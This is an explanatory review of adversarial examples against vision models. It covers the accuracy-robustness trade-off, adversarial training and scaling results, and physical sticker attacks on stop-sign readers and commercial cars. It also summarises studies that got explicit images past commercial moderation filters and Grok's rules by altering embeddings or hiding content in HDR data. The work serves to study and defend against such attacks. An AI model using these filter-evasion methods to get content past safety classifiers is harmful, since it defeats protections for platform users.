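Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same centre, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Zero is then three standard deviations from the centre, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. If *p* is 0.95, the strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier is more accurate if it ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones.

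An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature that far towards the wrong label. The average of the weak features then crosses zero, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature still gets 95% right.

One might hope to combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no combination can:

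if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.95, the fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19, which gives these limits:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The limit exists because some attacked inputs look exactly like unaltered inputs from the other class. After the attack, an input labelled +1 usually has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An unaltered input labelled −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it can get one right only by getting the other wrong. Inputs whose strong and weak features disagree make up 95% of the attacked inputs but only 5% of the unaltered ones, so giving up one point of clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy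 by at most 19 points.

More training data wouldn't help, because the proof covers every classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of the task. The training method only determines which kind of classifier results. Tsipras and colleagues showed this for a simple linear classifier, on a version of the task where the weak features are slightly stronger. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to *p*.

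The weak features correspond to the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues later found in real photos, though that team didn't measure how much the patterns improve accuracy in a network that already uses visible ones. Tsipras's team came closer to measuring this in a small experiment, training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. A classifier that used only the features most closely related to the label was fairly robust without any adversarial training. As the team let it use weaker features, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. The experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but on a much simpler task than recognising photos.

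### Whether real pictures leave room for both

The proof assumes that inputs from the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether pictures in commonly used collections do. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched for the closest pairs with different labels. One collection was Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

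| Collection | Closest pair between test and training sets | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Yang's team excluded a few noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 training pictures in SVHN. In every dataset, the smallest remaining distance between pictures of different classes was more than twice the largest change an attacker was allowed to make. With classes that far apart, an attacker can't turn a picture from one class into something that could equally be an altered picture from another.

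Yang and colleagues proved that if pictures of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to any change smaller than *r*. The classifier chooses the class of the picture nearest to its input. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by less than *r*. The original was at least 2*r* from every picture of a dog, so the altered picture is still more than *r* from all of them. It is closer to the original cat picture, so the classifier still answers "cat".

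Both proofs are correct, but they start from different assumptions. In Tsipras's task, the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the bell curves never reach zero, so any combination of features can occur in either class. Yang's proof assumes that the classes never come close to each other. The disagreement is about which assumption describes real pictures. Yang's team concluded from their measurements that the conflict between being accurate and being hard to fool is not intrinsic to image classification.

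The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. As Yang and colleagues acknowledged, a gap between the pictures in a collection doesn't establish a gap between all the pictures that could have been in it. Inputs from Tsipras's task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 3 on at least one of them, which is 50 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. A sample would therefore show wide gaps between the classes, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs from that task. Yang's guaranteed classifier also has to be built from every picture in each class, and a training set contains only a few of them.

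People are better evidence that the two goals are compatible. They recognise most pictures in these collections, and small changes hardly affect their answers, so it must be possible to be both robust and about as accurate as a person. Tsipras and colleagues mentioned this objection and replied that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, the conflict may affect only the last few points of accuracy, which networks can't gain from patterns that people can see.

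Even where a robust classifier exists, it may take more examples to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a linear task in which, according to Yang and colleagues, robustness takes more examples than accuracy alone. This is probably because a classifier trained on few examples has small errors in its weights, and an attacker can make thousands of them add up. More examples shrink these errors. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that it is hard to learn a classifier that stays robust on new pictures, and that the amount of training data is very important.

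### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that calculation:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here *L* is the loss, *x* is a training picture, *y* is its label, and δ is a change that stays within the budget. The inner part finds the change that does the most damage to the current network, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce that damage. On CIFAR-10, a typical recipe has a budget of 8/255 and goes like this:

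1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. Cut back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that it does better on the attacked pictures with their true labels.
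6. Move on to the next batch and start the attack afresh, because the network has changed.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat the fast gradient sign method. Repeating it this way is usually called projected gradient descent. Ten steps of 2/255 could move a value by 20/255, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and still have steps left to search from there.

Many recent recipes use a variant called TRADES, which trains the network on the clean picture and adds a penalty if the network classifies the attacked copy differently. A number β sets the size of the penalty, so the developer can favour clean accuracy or robustness. TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing but has held up better against attacks. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, the 2019 TRADES network for CIFAR-10 still has 53.08% robust accuracy. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and also records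 lower scores when someone finds a stronger attack.

### What it costs

The attack has to run again for every batch, which makes training slow. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

Robust training also lowers clean accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about ten points on ImageNet for transformers that reach 80% to 83% with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on the same designs. The table shows three of these methods, with robust accuracy measured under a ten-step attack.

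| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust (budget 0.031) | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust (budget 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's budget was six times as large. A ten-step attack can make a defence look better than it is, but Yang's team reached similar conclusions with another attack.

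The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was both accurate and robust on its training pictures, but much of that ability didn't carry over to new ones. It correctly labelled 99.8% of the unaltered training pictures and withstood the attack on about 93% of them. On new pictures, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. This favours the view that robust training needs more data or better methods, although memorising particular pictures is easier than recognising new ones.

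Yang's team then tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. On images of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network (with β set to 3) from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved, the first network had not reached a limit set by the task. The improved network's clean accuracy was still below the 96.7% of a network with ordinary training and dropout, but that network got only 1.5% right under attack.

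Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy when they had few training pictures, especially of handwritten digits. The altered copies of those pictures work as extra examples and stop the network from relying on chance patterns in a small training set. With more training pictures, adversarial training reduced accuracy instead.

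### What more computation and data buy

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. On RobustBench, the first widely accepted adversarially trained network, from 2018, classifies 87.14% of clean pictures and 44.04% of attacked pictures correctly. The top entry in April 2026, which Bartoldson's team published in 2024, classifies 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly. An ordinary network on the same list gets 94.78% of clean pictures right but none of the attacked ones.

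Clean and robust accuracy rose together as adversarial training improved, and a smaller share of inputs now need to be attacks for the defence to reduce total mistakes. The 2018 network makes fewer mistakes overall than that ordinary network once about 15% of inputs are attacks, and the 2024 network does so at 1.5%. The best ordinary classifiers get almost 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, and the 2024 network makes fewer mistakes than they do once about 8% of inputs are attacks.

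Some entries' scores also depend heavily on the attack. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, seemed to raise the top network's score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, a harder set of pictures with 100 classes instead of ten. A leading RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean accuracy but only 42.66% robust accuracy.

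To find out how far more computing power could take this, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the length of the attack, the type of loss and whether the training set included a million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation:

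robust accuracy = *C* × (computation)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take roughly five million times as much. (The exponent is a rounded figure, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 30,000 to more than 20 trillion.)

The curve describes one family of training recipes, not a general law. Others had already reached 71% on CIFAR-10 with far more generated pictures when Debenedetti and colleagues published their best result of 60.14%. They followed one earlier recipe as closely as they could and got 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%, which they took as evidence that such methods are sensitive to small details. They also found that robustness grew faster with computation when the training set included generated pictures.

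On ImageNet, more data made a large difference. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made large-scale adversarial training practical by doing most of it on shrunken pictures with very short attacks, then finishing with a short period on full-sized pictures with three-step attacks. Photos from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so they used the text half of a CLIP-type model to turn each caption into numbers that the image network learned to match. The table shows results for vision transformers of three sizes under a 20-step attack with a budget of 4/255.

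| Network | Added to the ImageNet training set | Computation (smallest = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | Nothing | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | Nothing | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | About a billion captioned photos | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

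Going from the large network to the huge one more than tripled the computation but hardly improved robustness without more training images. Adding images from ImageNet-21K improved the large network on both measures with no extra computation. This fits the idea that robust training needs more data than ordinary training, as it does in Schmidt's linear task.

The largest network Wang and colleagues trained had a billion weights and reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best was 78.9% and 59.6%, from a network by Liu and colleagues that needed about a twelfth of the computation. Twelve times the computation would have added only about 1.5 points of robustness on Debenedetti's curve, but the gain was 11.4 points. The group saw no sign that the gains were levelling off at the largest scale.

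The new network was also more accurate under attacks it hadn't trained against. It got 70.4% right when the limit applied to the overall change to the picture instead of each pixel value. With a limit on the sum of all the changes, it got 46.7%, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier network. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is close to the 85.8% of the best ordinarily trained ViT in Liu's comparison, but the ViT had learned from far fewer pictures. An ordinarily trained network with a billion photos would probably do better still, so training against attacks may lower clean accuracy by more than two points.

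More data and larger models help less when the network isn't trained against attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Using ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2%, and making the model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were black-box tests such as random changes, masks, blur and changes of style, and none searched for a particular model's weak points. The gains are therefore closer to better performance in poor viewing conditions than to resistance against a determined attacker. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted these attacks better than others trained on much larger collections.

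### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson's team tried to work out how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could ever become. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of different quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The quality of the generated pictures affects *B* and *E*, because a network can't learn from details that are wrong in the pictures.

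The formula helped the researchers use their computing budget better. It implied that earlier teams had used networks too big for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures, then beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights, by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation. The researchers' record of 73.71% came from a larger network trained on 500 million samples.

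With unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their record network used a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine further powers of ten, and better designs or training methods could change it. Still, the estimate suggests that scaling up current methods is unlikely to solve the problem.

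### More computation when answering

A system can also use more computation on each answer after training. Reasoning models do this by working through intermediate steps before they reply. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models used. Attacks generally succeeded less often as computation increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions. The team hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

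*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests whether extra reasoning computation helps vision-language models resist altered images, using white-box attacks. The extra computation helped more when a model was already fairly robust. Better performance on clean images didn't guarantee better performance on attacked ones. A robust image encoder may preserve enough of the real picture for further reasoning to help. If the attack corrupts the encoder's output, longer reasoning may only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

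Computation at answering time may therefore add to adversarial training without replacing it. The tests mostly covered smaller models, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* also cites concurrent work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when attackers could see the reasoning or the model acted on its own. The study's method avoids some of this risk by lengthening the prompt instead of the model's output.

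### People as the yardstick

Researchers usually call a change to an image harmless if people don't notice it or still see the same object, but such changes can mislead people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ordinary networks, then showed them to people very briefly. The changes led people to make more mistakes. People and networks therefore share some weaknesses, although Bartoldson and colleagues point out that such pictures fool people only when they have little time to look.

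Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an image that fooled it. People chose the machine's label more often than chance, even for images that look like meaningless patterns. This suggests that some of the machines' mistakes rest on things people can see, such as a texture that resembles a particular object. But people wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes. Someone can see why a machine would call a striped pattern a school bus without thinking it is one, and picking from a few suggested labels is much easier than naming the object unaided.

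Adversarial training narrows this difference. When Tsipras and colleagues allowed large changes to the pictures, attacks on ordinary networks produced what looked to people like noisy versions of the originals, while attacks on adversarially trained (robust) networks often produced what looked like members of another class. A robust network responds little to faint patterns, so an attacker has to add something visible, such as the outline of a different animal. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that pictures made by attacking a robust network also fool people more easily than those made by attacking an ordinary one, and Bartoldson's team reports that extra time may not help people with these pictures.

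This creates a problem for the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that their best network had got wrong. The three got about 64% right on average, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling that the formula had predicted. GPT-4 got 44% of the same 2,629 pictures right, which gives it an overall accuracy of 85.31% on the same assumption.

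The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted what people could see. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had turned the original object into a recognisable bird or deer. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network is still 17 points behind.

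The human accuracy figures are rough because only three people were tested, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that even unaltered ones can be hard to make out. The comparison also favours people in one respect. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so people were tested only on images altered to fool the network. Their accuracy under an attack designed for them could be well below 90%.

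The invalid pictures also weaken the argument based on the gaps between classes. No real photo of a deer in CIFAR-10 lies within 8/255 of a photo of a horse, so the classifier in Yang's proof would still label an altered photo of a horse as a horse. But a change of that size can sometimes make people see a deer, and a classifier then counts as robust only if it disagrees with them.

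## How do attacks fare against recognition systems in everyday use?

In the benchmark attacks on adversarially trained networks, the attacker can change every pixel the network receives and usually knows all its weights. Someone who wants to fool a car's sign reader rarely has either advantage, because the manufacturer keeps the network secret and the attacker can change the sign but not the image inside the camera. How much these attacks matter in practice depends on how well they work without those advantages and on whether attackers have easier methods.

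### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) is one of the best-known attempts to make an attack work outdoors. The attack had to work as distance, angle and light changed with a car's approach, and against backgrounds the attacker couldn't control. A camera may also miss very faint changes to a sign, and printers don't reproduce every colour accurately.

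Their method includes these obstacles in the search for a perturbation δ:

minimise over δ: λ × size(M·δ) + penalty for unprintable colours + average over many photos of loss(photo with M·δ fitted to the sign, "speed limit 45")

*M* is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. Because the last term averages over photos from different distances and angles, a single design has to work in all of them. The team searched the whole sign for the areas where changes had the most effect, then placed the mask there and shaped it like graffiti, which people expect to see on signs.

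The attackers targeted two classifiers that they had built themselves and knew completely. One was trained on 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on ordinary pictures. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The table shows how often each classifier gave the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Camera standing still | Camera in a moving car |
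|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure for a still camera comes from only 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the driving tests, the team filmed with a phone from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

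In all these tests, the researchers cropped the pictures by hand so that the sign was framed the same way. With looser automatic cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so careful cropping mainly helped the attackers control which wrong answer the classifier gave.

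A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. Eykholt's signs did not fool standard detectors, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method and fooled YOLO, a widely used detector, but this was a research model, not a commercial product.

### Four cars on a rooftop

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, made without knowing the system's internal details. It involved a single car system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented.

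Wang's team selected three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the adapted version of Eykholt's. All three had already transferred between research models in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks and aimed each at two public detectors in turn. They stuck the patches on a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour sign, then drove each car past three times. Only one of the cars could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign.

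The cars read the unaltered signs correctly every time. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign. Both were on the same car's stop-sign reader, and both worked in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit reader. The average success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Published transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle with it. Eykholt's attack had the lowest rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded.

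These tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. Three runs are enough to identify a highly reliable attack but not to rule out one that works only sometimes, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang's team also judged success by whether the car displayed the right sign when the driver needed it, so the results don't show whether a car would have failed to stop.

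All four cars read every ordinary sign, so the study can't show whether a more accurate sign reader is easier to fool. But it does show that a network's vulnerability to attack in the laboratory is a poor guide to a car's vulnerability.

### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory had protected some of the cars, so they showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, and they kept the detection until they had passed its position, however long that took.

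An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are *m* such moments and the attack has a chance *x* of working at each, the overall chances are:

hiding a real sign: x^m

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five moments, the two kinds of attack come out very differently:

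| Chance of success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Showing a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Wang's team applied a more detailed version of this calculation to printed stop signs and research detectors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, Eykholt's method hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but the calculated chance of hiding it throughout the car's approach was only 6.6%. The method worked almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At that closer range, a car that remembers the signs it detects would have detected the stop sign and kept it in memory.

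These formulas assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. But the same patch in the same light probably tends to work or fail throughout an approach. If it always worked throughout or failed throughout, a 50% chance at each moment would mean a 50% chance overall, not 3.1%. The true effect of memory is probably between these two cases.

Memory also doesn't explain which car was vulnerable. The car that the attacks fooled had memory, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader. Something else must have protected that car. Perhaps its network differed too much from the public detectors for the attacks to transfer. The manufacturers don't publish their designs, so Wang and colleagues could only suggest memory as one possible factor.

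Other sources of information probably didn't protect the cars. The test signs stood on a rooftop, so no map could have included them, and the team found no evidence in the manufacturers' public material that any of the tested brands combined the camera with other sources to read signs. A car that checked a map could presumably still register a hidden sign if the map listed it.

The fake-sign attack may be the greater concern because the systems' memory makes it easier. One published method had a calculated success rate on unfamiliar research detectors of 64.2% for showing a fake stop sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one. Wang's team didn't test fake signs on the four cars.

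### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A vandal can make drivers, human or automated, miss a stop sign by covering it or taking it down. Goodfellow wrote in his 2018 lecture that his toy game of small perturbations was "not a current, applied security problem".

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, developed this into an argument about costs. An attacker has no reason to use an expensive method when a cheap one works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace costs more than the calculation behind an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got through.

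The network is also only one part of the system an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, described how Facebook filters spam through several layers. In slides from 2023, they explain that the first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not find out which change to a picture worked. That makes it harder to find one successful image and keep submitting it.

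A 2021 contest showed why counting queries can understate the effort an attack takes. Teams had to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a detector whose details they didn't know. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on gradients.

To find out what attackers do outside contests, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case caused by adversarial examples. They used the term only for the kind of attack researchers study, not for every deliberately misleading input. They also examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about. There were about 9,000 of these in July 2022 alone, and most were unlike anything in the detector's training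 data. The team looked closely at a small sample of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

That sample could easily have missed the attacks Apruzzese and colleagues were looking for. Experts reviewed these pages because the detector was unsure about them, but a well-optimised adversarial example can make a network confidently wrong, as those made with the fast gradient sign method did. A phishing page like that would have passed as harmless without reaching the reviewers. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

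The search by Apruzzese's team is more than three years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese's team and adds no new search.

Lists of real-world attacks should also be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its objections is that academics carried out some of them without malice, occasionally against products in use, so it is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously.

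### Criminals who alter pictures

Content filters provide much clearer evidence of real attackers. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, for pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. They confirmed more than 4,000.

The advertisers had added noise or texture, blurred parts of the picture, or converted it to greyscale, apparently because many filters look for skin colours. One image showed different content on a white background than on a black one. People could easily see most of these changes, but that didn't matter as long as the picture still attracted customers. An academic attacker who limits the perturbation to a few pixel levels has a harder problem than these advertisers did.

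The team found that 35.6% of the altered images got past all four detectors it tried, including Google's and Baidu's. This isn't the advertisers' success rate, because the team counted only images that at least one detector had missed, which raises the figure, and the platforms may have removed other images before the search.

Still, this is a documented case of evading image recognition for profit, and it meets Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example. Blurring a picture doesn't require computing gradients, so the case also fits the title of Apruzzese's paper. Tests on commercial services at the time gave similar results. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) found that random noise could get pornographic images past filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

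More recent tests show that optimised perturbations can also work on commercial filters. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered an explicit picture so that its embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces for it, matched that of a doll. Two commercial filters no longer flagged the picture, and three image-generating models turned it into cartoons that kept the explicit content. The researchers also tested xAI's Grok, which applied stricter rules to pictures of women than to pictures of men. When they altered pictures of women so that their embeddings resembled those of pictures of men, Grok accepted 81% of the requests.

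Other attacks bypass the recogniser. Some image files contain an ordinary picture plus extra data that a high-dynamic-range (HDR) screen uses to display a brighter version. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes files in which the ordinary picture is harmless and the HDR version is explicit. Moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tencent detected no sexual content in any of the test images, and their verdicts matched the harmless picture. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help if it only received the harmless picture. The service would first have to render the HDR version, which is an ordinary engineering task.

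Both 2026 studies are researchers' tests, so they show what attackers could do but are not evidence that criminals have done it. They also weaken the argument that these attacks take too much effort. If a published method can reliably get pictures past several services, someone can build it into a tool once and share it with people who know nothing about gradients. Whether anyone does so will depend partly on how well blurring pictures or converting them to greyscale still works.

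### Recognising faces

An attacker who wants to avoid identification by a face recognition system only has to prevent a correct match. To enter a secure building, in Goodfellow's example, the attacker has to pass as a particular person with access, which requires a targeted attack and is usually harder.

Attackers face smaller physical obstacles with everyday recognition systems than on a road. Eykholt and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which researchers fooled a face recogniser by printing a perturbation on glasses frames. It worked in steady conditions, with little change in pose, distance or light. A car's camera never has such conditions, but a camera at a door often does. Changing views, which hamper attacks on road signs, therefore probably offer less protection at a door. A guard there could still notice the odd glasses.

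The attacks in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also made commercial vision-language models mistake one public figure for another chosen by the attacker. They altered digital images, which is much easier than altering a live face. Neither result shows how often impostors get past the face recognition that banks or border posts use.

### Are reliable systems more tempting targets?

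Better recognition could increase the danger from attacks even if it made each attack less likely to succeed. When a system rarely makes mistakes, people use it in more places and check it less, and attackers gain more by fooling it. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The claim that more accurate systems become more widely used has the most support. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, report that security companies began to use detectors that compare a page's appearance with well-known brands because the technique had done well in research. Wang and colleagues found traffic-sign readers in cars from at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, though this doesn't show that carmakers adopted them for their accuracy.

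People may check accurate systems less, but none of these studies measured this. The phishing detector still sent thousands of pages a month to human experts. But it chose pages it was uncertain about, so a detector that became more confident as it improved would send fewer, and people would see fewer of its mistakes.

Reducing human review could cancel out an improvement in recognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old filter misses 200 of every 1,000 altered images. Reviewers check half of the images it passes and catch every altered one they check, so 100 get through. A new filter misses only 100, but the company has dismissed the reviewers, so 100 still get through. If the company also uses the new filter on a second site of the same size, the total doubles to 200.

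The same applies to cars. A driver watching the road will see a stop sign with stickers on it, even if the dashboard display is wrong. The failure becomes dangerous when the driver has come to depend on the display or the car acts on the reading by itself. Wang's team mentioned both possibilities but did not test them.

Yuan's study partly supports the third step. The advertisers went to considerable trouble to get past the filters. The team linked 1,676 hijacked accounts to the images, and a single campaign used 1,325 altered pictures to promote sexual apps. Filters in wide use clearly attract people who want to evade them. But the study didn't compare periods with better and worse filters, so it can't show that accuracy increased the number of attacks. A better filter may also discourage many of the people who would have got past the old one by blurring a picture.

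## Why did learning to read open vision models to attack by written words?

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described an attack that depends on the model reading text correctly, unlike road-sign stickers, blurred adverts and computed perturbations, which all make a recogniser misjudge what is in front of it. They taped paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP, the company's new image model, classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in that answer than it had been in the correct one.

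### How CLIP learned to read

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them together on pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. In outline, each step of the training works like this:

1. Take a batch of pictures and their captions, and run them through the two encoders.
2. Score every picture against every caption in the batch.
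3. Adjust both encoders so that each picture scores higher with its own caption and lower with the others.

The score measures how closely the picture's list, *v*, and the caption's list, *t*, point in the same direction:

score = (*v* · *t*) / (|*v*| × |*t*|)

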